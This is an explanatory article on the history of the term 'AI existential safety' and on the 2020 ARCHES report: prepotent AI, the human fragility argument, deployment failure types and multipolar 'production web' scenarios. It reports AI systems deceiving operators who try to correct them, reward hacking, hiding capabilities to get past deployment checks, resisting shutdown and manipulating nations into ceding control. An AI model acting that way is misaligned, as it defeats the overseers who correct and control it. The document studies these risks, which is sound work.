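# "AI existential safety": the origin, meaning and use of the term

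## What "AI safety", "alignment" and "existential risk" meant before 2020

AI existential safety is research meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing human extinction or, in wider definitions, a catastrophe of comparable moral weight. The term was proposed in 2020 by Andrew Critch, a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and David Krueger, a machine learning researcher about to finish a doctorate. It appeared in their joint report, ARCHES, which CHAI (2020) announced on 30 May. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that Filan (2025) ranks among the oldest and most prominent organizations in the field, later used the phrase for its fellowships and for a public list of academics.

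Before 2020, researchers discussed the subject using the terms "existential risk", "AI safety" and "AI alignment", and many treated the last two as near-synonyms. But by 2020, a person could work on AI safety or alignment without thinking about extinction.

### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard definition in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). Under this definition, a risk is existential if it threatens to wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper sorts risks by how many people they reach (personal, local or global) and how badly they affect each person (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are both global and terminal. Genocide is not in this category because it is local, nor is the thinning of the ozone layer, because humanity can recover from it.

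The second half of that definition covers more than extinction. Bostrom counted life in prison, like death, as a terminal outcome for a person, and he applied the same idea to the species. He divided existential risks into four classes. In a "bang", humanity suddenly goes extinct. In a "crunch", people live on but never reach the far more advanced condition he called posthumanity. In a "shriek", they reach it, but in a form that realizes only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilization slowly and irrevocably loses the things we value.

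In one of Bostrom's shrieks, a small group controls the first superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, and chooses its goals. The group uses it to install an intolerant world government that nobody can ever overthrow. Bostrom counts this as an existential catastrophe in the wide sense, even though billions of people may go on living, because the regime is permanent. By contrast, he classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

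Other writers use "existential risk" more narrowly, to mean only human extinction. This sense has a practical advantage, because people who disagree about the good life can still agree that they don't want everyone to die. Bostrom conceded that, with his broader sense, nobody can say which futures are shrieks without first knowing what is desirable.

Even extinction needs careful definition, though. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a case in which Earth becomes uninhabitable but humans, or successors like them in the relevant respects, live comparably well on other planets. That should not count as a catastrophe of this kind, so neither "the human species" nor "life on Earth" is quite the right thing to protect. Among his bangs, Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar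 system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. That machine is itself intelligent and comes from Earth. If it also counts as life, then "Earth-originating intelligent life", read literally, has survived, a problem that the term "human extinction" avoids.

### Alignment

"Alignment" entered AI research with no apparent connection to any of this. Shapiro and Shachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, started from the principal-agent problem: a principal delegates a task to an agent who has different values, cannot rely on trust alone, and so looks for incentives that will make the agent serve the principal's aims. They studied a harder version, in which the principal is a human user, the agent is a machine with a limited range of perceptions and actions, and the two do not frame the problem in the same terms. The paper identifies conditions necessary for trust between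 them and gives a constructive proof that those conditions can always be created.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) credits this paper as the first to bring the concept of alignment into AI research. He notes that the later alignment literature motivated by existential safety does not cite it. Later researchers probably arrived at the word independently.

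Other terms came before "alignment". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, wrote about "Friendly AI", meaning a system that is benevolent overall and acts to humanity's benefit (Burden and colleagues, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, 2023). Bostrom wrote about the "control problem". The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and on 23 December 2014 it released a research agenda with "aligning" in the title (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014).

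*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda, calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Soares and Fallenstein argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligent system would by default have a reason to take the resources humanity is using and to deceive operators who tried to correct it. Avoiding this, they argue, requires getting a system to pursue its given goals reliably, specifying goals that are in fact beneficial, and making sure the system helps its programmers fix the mistakes they will inevitably make in the first version.

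Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing could establish this. In their example, researchers used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to build an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Nobody had anticipated that solution, and a simulation of the board that included only the seemingly relevant features would never have revealed it. A system more intelligent than its makers could find even stranger solutions, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of why a design would work before anyone relied on it.

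Paul Christiano, a researcher who had earlier followed Bostrom in speaking of control, gave a much less demanding definition of alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when the AI "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He counts an AI as aligned even if it goes out to buy apples for H when H actually prefers oranges, because it believes H likes apples and its motives are fine. More knowledge would make the AI a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

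Critch calls the two standards "intent alignment", where a system tries to do what someone wants, and "impact alignment", where it actually does so. The apple buyer has only the first. A system can also have only the second, if it does exactly what its operator wants, for now, because that happens to serve another goal it is pursuing. Such a system is misaligned by Christiano's definition, even though its results look faultless.

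Christiano chose the weaker standard because a broader definition would include many subproblems that he considered much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. He wanted a name for the urgent part alone. He called his definition "extremely imprecise", since it is unclear what it means for a machine to try to do something. The objective that training optimized isn't necessarily what the machine is trying to achieve, just as evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness but humans don't go through life trying to maximize it. He thought the phrase "what H wants" was even more problematic.

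An AI could meet the weaker standard and still cause human extinction. Christiano himself lists building an unaligned AI, while trying to build an aligned one, among the things an aligned AI might do. Solving alignment in his sense would stop an AI from working against its operator, which may well be the largest danger, but it would not stop a well-meaning AI from making a fatal error.

An aligned system can still cause an existential catastrophe, depending on whose wishes it carries out. In Bostrom's world-government case, the superintelligence does what its owners ask. This satisfies both Christiano's definition and impact alignment, yet the result is an existential catastrophe in the wide sense. Soares and Fallenstein's definition excludes this case because it requires the system's goals to be beneficial, but whether a system is aligned then depends on what is good for humanity. Burden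 and colleagues later defined an aligned system as one that follows the values of "a particular entity", which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

The field had not settled on any of these by the end of the decade. In a December 2018 literature survey, *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, Carroll found no single accepted definition, though Christiano's had gained some traction. Christiano had no strong view on whether his problem should be called "alignment", but he insisted that it needed a name.

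### AI safety, short-term and long-term

While "alignment" was acquiring several meanings, "AI safety" was becoming broader. An early step was a 2015 conference on the future of AI and the open letter that followed, which FLI hosted on its website and which collected more than 8,000 signatures. The document behind the letter was Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which *AI Magazine* had already printed in 2015. It has separate parts on short-term and long-term priorities.

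The short-term part covers forecasts of which jobs machines will take over, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the engineering of systems that behave as intended. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The long-term part concerns systems that surpass human performance at most cognitive tasks, including systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Russell and colleagues argued that a non-negligible probability of such machines was enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They did not claim that the machines were coming soon.

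The labels referred to time, but the two lists differed largely in how capable the machines were and how much was at stake, which caused confusion. Prunkl (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found the distinction ambiguous and inconsistently used, and argued that it poorly captured the real differences in researchers' priorities. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger objects more specifically that calling existential risk "long-term" assumed it was far away. The scheme had no natural place for someone who expected dangerous AI within a decade.

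The best-known example of the broader "AI safety" is Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Its subject is accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. To illustrate its five research problems it uses an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Avoiding side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
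- Avoiding reward hacking: rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it has to treat a stray phone differently from a stray candy wrapper, though it can only occasionally ask people what they have lost.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with ways of mopping, but must never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

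None of these examples involves human extinction, and Amodei and colleagues chose them with that in mind. They acknowledged the public discussion of superintelligence but wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to speculation without precision. In a section on related efforts, they listed Bostrom's Oxford institute and MIRI under "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. The separation was not complete. Christiano, one of the co-authors, was supported by an FLI grant. They also thanked Krueger for feedback, and one of the papers they cited as MIRI's work is by Critch.

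A good argument for the broad approach was that a robot that hides a mess to collect its reward and a superintelligence that games its objective at humanity's expense fail in the same way, and researchers can run experiments on the robot. Amodei and colleagues expected such work to help against both short-term and long-term risks. The paper widened "safety" to include accidental harm of any size, but it listed the deliberate misuse of AI separately, as a related problem alongside privacy and fairness. Under that definition, a superintelligence that faithfully carried out a tyrant's orders would not be a safety failure.

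In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) agreed that "AI safety" ought to cover problems large and small, but some people kept using the term specifically for extinction risk. In remarks quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), Critch recalled that talk of AI safety became normal around 2015 and 2016, which he called a huge accomplishment, and that people worried about extinction then used the phrase as a euphemism. He wasn't sure this had been a mistake, given how hard it had been to talk about bad outcomes at all, but by 2020 he thought it had become a real problem.

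It is unclear whether the words "existential safety" appeared in print before 2020. Krueger writes that people popularized the term to fight the dilution of "AI safety", which doesn't establish who used it first. The history by Burden and colleagues has "AI existential safety" in its subtitle and goes back to Alan Turing, but it applies the label in hindsight to writers who used other names for their work. Its opening definition matches, almost word for word, one that Critch published in November 2020.

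## How the 2020 ARCHES report defined existential safety

Critch and Krueger wrote at the start of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at any length. They used "existential safety" to mean humanity's safety from extinction, and aimed to show AI researchers how ordinary technical work might contribute to it.

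### A subject missing from the research agendas

To back up their claim, Critch and Krueger reviewed five earlier agendas and found no direct discussion of existential risk in any of them. The agendas were those by Soares and Fallenstein, Russell and colleagues, and Amodei and colleagues, along with Taylor and colleagues' *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) and Leike and colleagues' *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018).

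The gap was partly one of wording. Soares and Fallenstein had warned of "catastrophic damage", and Taylor and colleagues cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in their introduction. Critch and Krueger acknowledged a large body of writing on the risk, much of it informal, non-technical or framed in other terms. They also quoted a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which machine learning researchers gave a median probability of 5% that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans would turn out "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run. The survey gave human extinction as an example of such an outcome.

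Critch and Krueger suggested four reasons why so little of this had reached technical papers. Existential safety involves so many people, present and future, that a single researcher can hardly pursue it alone. Computer scientists did not usually write about the harm their inventions might do. Most research that could help prevent extinction also helps with smaller problems, and authors tend to explain it in terms of those because they are more concrete. Finally, the public first encountered the idea in science fiction, and sensational press coverage put some academics off.

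These are guesses, and Critch and Krueger did not try to establish which mattered most. The overlap with smaller problems fits the evidence well, since Amodei and colleagues deliberately used a cleaning robot to explain their work. Critch and Krueger welcomed that overlap because it gave people worried about extinction a reason to collaborate with people working on present-day safety and ethics. They criticized the custom of silence on harms, quoting a 2018 statement in which Hecht and colleagues compared computer scientists to doctors who write only about a treatment's benefits and ignore its side effects.

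Critch's web page for *ARCHES* says the report aims to represent the many ways in which AI research bears on existential safety and to introduce a concept called prepotence. He hoped to make AI existential safety "a less-ambiguously-defined area of positive interest". The report was not meant to persuade skeptics, and Critch and Krueger said they were not trying to show that extinction was likely or that preventing it should override other ethical goals.

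Critch and Krueger justified worrying about human-made extinction by arguing that if humans go extinct within a century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause. Humanity has survived natural hazards for the past 100 centuries, so Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, puts the chance of a natural extinction in the next century at 1/(100 + 2), or about 1%. Their conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it also requires the human-made risk to be well above 1%, which the formula can't show. *Extinction of the human species*, a later review of the scholarship, describes extinction more cautiously as something that "may seem unlikely, but cannot be ruled out".

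### Why only extinction

Critch and Krueger gave concreteness and agreeability as their reasons for restricting the report to extinction. Thinking about future catastrophes in general involves a lot of speculation, including about which outcomes should count as catastrophes. Human survival is easier to define, and nearly everyone wants it. They thought computer scientists could have a more focused discussion with such an outcome in mind.

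This definition excluded any global catastrophe that some humans would survive, even one that killed billions. Critch and Krueger expected that many methods for preventing extinction would also help prevent such catastrophes, but left readers to judge which methods would.

Critch and Krueger also left out "suboptimal futures", in which humanity survives but never flourishes as it could have. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the worst of these. Critch and Krueger didn't want to debate what makes a future suboptimal, and added that such futures "do not naively belong under the heading 'existential'". That is a reasonable point about how most people would understand the word, but the philosophers who had made "existential risk" familiar used it more broadly.

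"Provably beneficial" AI, meaning AI that provably benefits the whole of human society, is a more ambitious goal than existential safety. Such AI would presumably preserve humanity's ability to avoid extinction, but AI can be existentially safe without being provably beneficial. Proving that a system benefits humanity requires deciding what counts as a benefit, which is hard because people's preferences are vague, change over time and conflict. Critch and Krueger wanted researchers to be able to work on existential safety without settling this first.

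AI could help people invent new weapons, including biological ones, that might cause extinction. Critch and Krueger called these "hazardous deliverables" but did not explicitly address them in their research directions. They also set aside the question of whether humanity would have survived if only digital emulations of human minds remained, because they suspected the answer would make little difference to present-day research.

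In *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong, a reader called extinction a clear but "maybe overly restrictive" boundary. Under ARCHES's definition, researchers could fully achieve existential safety and still leave humanity under a permanent tyranny.

### How present-day safety and ethics fit in

Critch and Krueger wrote that the AI systems deployed at the time posed no existential risk, because their capabilities and scope of application were too limited.

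That statement was about 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and can't be assumed to hold now. AI systems have since become far more capable and are used for far more purposes. Opinion has also changed. In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. AI companies also began to specify which capabilities would make a system too dangerous to treat as an ordinary product. Anthropic, for example, associated a higher level of safeguards with a system "unambiguously capable of replicating, accumulating resources, and avoiding being shut down", as quoted in *The Problem*, an essay on extinction risk from AI. These changes don't prove that a deployed system now poses an existential risk, but a developer who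 says that its system doesn't pose one now has to give evidence about that system.

Critch and Krueger also said that solving present-day safety problems might help with existential safety later. For example, a method for making self-driving cars less likely to kill people might also work on much more powerful systems, but it might not. They warned that a technique that works on today's systems but fails on stronger ones could give developers a false sense of security, which would be worse than knowing they had no technique. They considered finding out which methods will carry over to be an important research problem in itself.

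Critch and Krueger also argued that problems outside safety could become relevant to existential safety. Unfair or unaccountable AI systems often cause no physical harm, so many people treat them as a matter of ethics. But badly governed human institutions can endanger the public, and Critch and Krueger expected the same of AI once its effects were large enough. They did not claim that every problem in AI ethics would become a matter of survival, only that nobody can rule a problem out merely because people don't call it a safety problem today.

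### Prepotent and unsurvivable AI

Most earlier discussions of extinction had centered on superintelligence. Critch and Krueger wanted a concept that assumed less, and so introduced "prepotence". An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that meets two conditions:

- The transformation is at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
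- No group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse it, even if every one of them suddenly agreed to. Merely changing the form of the transformation does not count as stopping it.

The first condition alone roughly matches "transformative AI", a term from the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research. The second condition makes such a system so dangerous. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the problem in 1960, when he wrote about machines that act too fast and irrevocably for people to interfere in time. Anthropic's threshold is also close to the second condition, since a system that can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely would be very hard to stop, but it doesn't require the system to transform the Earth.

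Critch and Krueger named three capabilities that might make a system prepotent. A "technologically autonomous" system could outperform the world's best scientists and engineers combined, and might then expand its industry as humans have expanded theirs at the expense of other animals. A system might instead copy itself and consume resources faster than civilization could respond. Or it might be so good at social manipulation that nations ceded control of their resources to it. They cited the role of one man's speeches in bringing about the Holocaust as evidence that words alone can do enormous damage.

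ARCHES illustrated fast replication with a virus, which can destroy a large animal without being more intelligent than it in any ordinary sense. The virus only has to solve the narrow problem of getting past the immune system. Similarly, an AI system that was good at a few of the right things might overwhelm humanity without being a superintelligence, which would have to outdo people in practically every field. In its announcement of the report, CHAI added that prepotence was likely to come before superintelligence.

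The case for treating prepotence as a lower bar than superintelligence depends mostly on ARCHES's examples of replication and manipulation, because a machine that outperforms all the world's top scientists and engineers together is not obviously weaker than a superintelligence.

Prepotence doesn't require an agent with goals, either. Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable rely on it behaving somewhat like a rational agent that pursues objectives. Critch and Krueger defined prepotence purely by a system's effects on the world. They also defined an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whoever built them and whether or not they cooperate. The software of a thousand rival companies could therefore count as one prepotent system, even if none of it pursued goals.

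Some skeptics start from a similar observation but reach the opposite conclusion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes an "Argument from Human Frailty", which holds that AI becomes dangerous mainly through human failings, such as believing hype or making poor decisions, and doesn't need to be superintelligent to do so. Its proponents infer that serious harm is more likely than extinction and that takeover scenarios deserve less attention. Critch and Krueger would accept much of the premise, but they disagree with these skeptics about how much harm ordinary failures could cause as they accumulate.

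A prepotent system is "unsurvivable" if its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species can't survive. Critch and Krueger also called such a system "misaligned prepotent AI", or MPAI. They based the definition on human survival because people disagree about what it would mean to align a machine with all of humanity. This makes the meaning of "misaligned" unusually narrow, since a prepotent system that kept everyone alive in misery would not be misaligned. Critch and Krueger accepted that other writers might want a different threshold.

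These categories imply a sequence. People may still be able to undo the effects of a transformative system after deploying it. Once the system is prepotent, they can no longer stop the transformation but may be able to steer it. Once it is unsurvivable, they can't prevent extinction. A system can pass from one stage to the next while in use, so testing it before release would not be enough.

### The human fragility argument

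None of this shows that a prepotent system would be unsurvivable. It might transform the Earth into somewhere pleasant. Critch and Krueger thought this unlikely to happen by chance, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions. They need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and tolerable temperature, air pressure and radiation, and they need certain poisons to be absent. Machines can already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars.
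2. By definition, a prepotent system would change the Earth on a global scale, and humans could not stop it.
3. Many kinds of change, if they went on compounding, would eventually violate at least one of those conditions. Any particular route may be improbable, but there are many routes and one is enough.
4. So unless people make an effort to keep a prepotent system safe, deploying it will probably make the Earth unsurvivable.

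The biology is undisputed, and the claim about global change is true by definition. Most possible states of the Earth would kill us, but it is harder to show that a given prepotent AI system would probably bring one of them about. Critch and Krueger argue for this by comparison, writing that an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI system would most likely be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be.

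But AI systems are not generated arbitrarily, because developers train them to be useful to people and discard many that are visibly harmful. Unlike a random planet, the one a prepotent system would transform also starts out with humans living on it. Humanity's own transformation of the Earth, the only known case on this scale, has so far left it habitable for us.

People all need the same air and food, which gives them some reason to stop before they ruin either. Machines would lack that reason unless somebody built it in. Training a system to please its customers selects for effects that customers notice, and they may not notice a slow change in the soil or the atmosphere. Critch and Krueger point out that even humanity, with its own survival at stake, has come to endanger itself through environmental damage.

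ARCHES acknowledges that how likely a prepotent system is to be unsurvivable depends on which systems people are likely to build, and that this depends on how much coordinated effort they put into safety. It does not try to estimate how much effort would be enough. It cites Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which implies that tightly coupled, complex systems fail catastrophically by default, but also research on organizations that have run hazardous systems for decades without serious incident. The report also raises the question of why anyone should take the risk when people could build highly beneficial AI that isn't prepotent.

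The argument is best read as a claim about the burden of proof. It gives good reason to demand evidence of safety before anyone deploys a prepotent system, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate the odds of catastrophe. CHAI's description of prepotence as a "substantial (arguably inevitable)" existential threat is stronger than the argument supports.

A later study asked how AI might deliberately kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team found humanity surprisingly hard to eliminate. Detonating all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would spare more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could perhaps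 approach 100% lethality, but isolated communities would still be hard to reach. The most worrying case was a group of industrial gases that warm the atmosphere far more strongly than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic that humans produce in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

The finding about gases supports the claim that human life depends on narrow conditions. But Vermeer's team concluded that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would have to aim to cause extinction, control the relevant physical systems, be able to hide its actions and persuade humans to help it, and be able to keep operating without them. That conclusion is in tension with Critch and Krueger's view that extinction could be a side effect.

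Vermeer's team, however, imagined an attack on a humanity that could still resist, hide and rebuild, whereas Critch and Krueger asked what would follow after people had lost the power to stop a global transformation. In its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory argued that taking control of a population requires far fewer deaths than killing it. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam had killed 1,150 people. After such a loss of control, the Observatory argued, extinction could come by any means and over any length of time. Neither this argument nor the fragility argument explains how an AI system would gain control.

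### Five ways to deploy unsurvivable AI

Critch and Krueger next asked how people could make the mistake of deploying an unsurvivable system. They arranged the possibilities as a decision tree about its developers, and each question applies only if the answer to the previous one was no:

- Was there no single team primarily responsible for developing the technology? Then the event is type 1a, uncoordinated development.
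- Did the responsible team fail to recognize in advance that the technology was prepotent, or would become so? This is type 1b, unrecognized prepotence.
- Did the team fail to recognize that it was misaligned, or would become so? This is type 1c, unrecognized misalignment.
- Did the deployment happen without the team's permission? This is type 1d, involuntary deployment.
- Anything left is type 1e, voluntary deployment.

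The tree covers every case because the last branch includes whatever the others leave out, but it is useful because its branches call for different remedies. Covering every case isn't enough. In *TASRA* (2023), a later classification of AI risks that also uses a decision tree, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell note that sorting harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, but would teach us nothing.

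Better alignment methods, for instance, would help a team that might otherwise misjudge whether its system is aligned more than a team that doesn't realize how powerful its system is. Critch and Krueger thought the second mistake could easily lead to the first, because a team that underestimates what a system can do will base its safety measures on false assumptions. They also acknowledged that a system might obscure its capabilities, either because it had learned to get around the measures keeping it from deployment or because developers kept discarding systems whose dangerous abilities were visible.

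Involuntary deployment includes accidental release, which ARCHES compares to a nuclear meltdown, and theft by hackers or soldiers. It also includes the case where a system doesn't change but might become unsurvivable because a war has destroyed much of humanity's ability to cope.

Voluntary deployment might come from people who don't care whether humanity survives, or from a military or terrorist group that wrongly believes it can control the system and use it to threaten its enemies. Critch and Krueger also suggested that morally confusing arguments might persuade developers who would normally want to protect people, and that an AI system might produce those arguments.

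### Social conditions and the machine economy

Critch and Krueger also described four social conditions that make the deployment of unsurvivable AI more likely. They treated these as a second tier of risks, behind the immediate causes, and did not claim that the list was complete.

Type 2a is an unsafe development race, in which teams competing for wealth or power may divert resources from safety to capabilities even when they all understand the danger. Such a race makes each branch of the decision tree more likely, because hurried teams coordinate less, test less and guard their systems less well. A losing military group might also deploy its system out of desperation.

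Type 2c is human enfeeblement. If machines do most physical and mental work, people may become physically and mentally weaker, and worse at managing the dangerous technologies they have inherited. Critch and Krueger proposed tracking abilities such as attention span, numeracy and working memory, so that society would notice a decline.

ARCHES develops Type 2b, the economic displacement of humans, more fully than its other examples, to show how a catastrophe could happen with no developer responsible for it. In this scenario, idealistic people set up autonomous corporations to make finance or manufacturing more efficient. The corporations outcompete human institutions and spread into mining, oil and forestry, which supply the others with raw materials. Eventually, a group of them can sustain and expand an economy entirely without humans. People then have nothing the corporations need, so they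 lose the leverage that trade had given them. The machine economy as a whole may now be prepotent. By the fragility argument, its consumption and waste would be hazardous to humans unless the corporations coordinated to provide something like welfare and environmental protection for people who no longer contributed anything.

No single team or government would have built this economy or decided to deploy it, so it belongs to type 1a. In a Future of Life Institute interview about the report, Critch said the most likely source of existential risk was side effects of this general kind, which come from many AI systems and their owners competing.

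He developed the idea further the following year in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In its main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other, forming a "production web" that needs no outside input. Consumers get many cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too essential to basic needs to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out.

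Critch told three versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. All three end the same way, because competitive pressure pushes in the same direction whichever job is automated first. He concluded that fixing or shutting down one company's system might achieve little while that pressure remained.

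An obvious objection is that the companies in these stories must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, because software that really served a company's shareholders would have no reason to let them suffocate. The best reply is that alignment comes in degrees. A board might tell its automated chief executive to consult it less often, because rivals that don't stop to consult are faster. The software would be obeying the board, and each board might wish that all the others would slow down, yet every such decision would make the companies a little less responsive to people. This reply is plausible, but it assumes that the boards, their governments and their very capable software all fail to negotiate a solution, even as the damage becomes obvious.

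Such an economy may not fit the definition of prepotence, because a system is prepotent only if people could not stop it even by unanimous agreement. An economy that everyone could dismantle together, but that nobody manages to organize against, doesn't yet qualify. In the version with the automated banks, governments can't shut the companies down without fighting a civil war against the people who depend on them, so the obstacle is a failure to agree. Critch and Krueger noticed a related gap, which is that humanity might go extinct by failing to act "right to the very end", even though it could have prevented extinction at every point. They called this possibly very important, but chose not to focus on it.

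Later work has focused more on these slower failures. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Krueger co-wrote, cites ARCHES and draws on a passage in which Critch and Russell describe industries automating until they can "fully sustain a non-human economy". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while human power erodes.

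### Poor discussion as a risk

Type 2d is the failure to discuss existential safety well. Critch and Krueger listed it, along with development races and the displacement of human workers, among the conditions that make extinction more likely. If researchers and institutions can't talk about a danger, they can't assess it together, and individuals lose the chance to correct their own judgment by talking to others.

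They described four ways this could happen. Too many false alarms could make people stop listening. The subject could become tied to political parties, as climate change had. Researchers might come to see what they know as too dangerous to share, which would make collaboration harder. And association with science fiction could make the topic seem frivolous.

Avoiding some of these dangers can worsen others. Fear of raising a false alarm can distort what experts tell the public, and Critch and Krueger cite research suggesting that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. Secrecy is also sometimes justified. Critch and Krueger recommend some discretion in publishing research on the resources a team would need to build prepotent AI, because malicious groups might use it as a guide.

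Part of this had already happened by 2020, since two of the reasons ARCHES gave for the silence in technical papers, the association with science fiction and the custom of not writing about harms, are examples of poor discussion. ARCHES proposed no technical research as a remedy. It suggested that social scientists might help, and that someone should track whether AI researchers feel comfortable saying what they believe and whether expert and public opinion agree.

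The danger is now discussed more openly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda with contacts at MIRI, mentions extinction in its title, though it covers policy rather than technical research. In June 2026, Hiscott (2026) reported in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that discussion of AI safety had entered the political mainstream. This is not yet politicization in Critch and Krueger's sense, which requires people's views on the risk to align with their party or ideology.

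## What research ARCHES counted as relevant to existential safety

Much of ARCHES is a survey of 29 research directions that Critch and Krueger picked for their potential to improve existential safety. They deliberately drew the directions from different parts of AI research, whether or not they counted as safety or ethics research, and expected people to pursue many of them for unrelated reasons. They also allowed directions that could have harmful side effects, because a list of harmless research would have been "a very empty document". They discussed the possible side effects of each direction but did not rank the directions.

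Earlier research was mostly about how one AI system could serve one person or institution. Critch and Krueger saw this focus in most of the technical work that people cited as relevant to catastrophic risk, under labels such as "AI safety" and "long-term AI safety". They cited the agendas of Soares and Fallenstein, Taylor and colleagues, and Leike and colleagues as approaches to this problem of one user and one system. They took the problem of scalable oversight from Amodei and colleagues and applied it to hierarchies of AI systems. Russell and colleagues are among the many writers they cited on unemployment caused by automation, a trend that ARCHES extrapolates to human extinction. ARCHES still has more research directions on one user and one system than on any other combination, but 17 of its 29 directions involve more than one stakeholder or system.

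### Delegation and its four cases

Critch and Krueger described the relationship between people and AI as one of delegation: people who want something done hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. They named four cases, always counting the humans first:

- Single/single: one person uses one AI system.
- Single/multi: one company runs a fleet of AI systems.
- Multi/single: a committee with differing views oversees one system.
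- Multi/multi: many people or institutions each rely on systems that affect one another, as self-driving cars from rival manufacturers do on the same road.

An institution counts as a single stakeholder if it is so well organized that an AI system could treat it as one person. It is an open question when institutions meet that condition. AI systems count as separate if each has fast connections between its own parts but only slow ones to the others. If separate systems serve a common purpose, researchers can model their task as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which each system sees only part of the situation and chooses its own actions, but all of them share one reward. It is hard to find rules of behavior that work well together when no system sees everything the others see.

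Critch and Krueger preferred "delegation" to "alignment" because it extends more naturally to groups. The meaning of "aligned" is fairly clear for one system and one person, but much less clear for one system and several people who disagree. With several systems, "aligned" could also describe either each system separately or their combined effect.

According to ARCHES, successful delegation depends on three human capabilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey what it should do, whether through code, training data or a keyboard. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for example by shutting the system down. ARCHES compares this to a chief executive, Alice, and her employee, Bob. Alice needs to know what Bob can do, explain what she wants,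 and be able to revoke his building access if he starts behaving erratically.

Christiano defined alignment by what a machine is trying to do. The three capabilities are human ones, so they apply equally to software with nothing like a motive, and they keep responsibility with the people who use it.

### The multiplicity thesis

Critch and Krueger argued that one user with one powerful system would not remain the situation for long, for four reasons:

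- Outsiders will want to own the system or share control of it, because it can have so much impact.
- Its creators may disagree about how to use it. They may never have settled the question, especially if they doubted that they would succeed, and success raises the stakes.
- The creators can make money by copying the system and selling the copies.
- Other research groups that see what the system can do will have intellectual and economic reasons to reproduce it.

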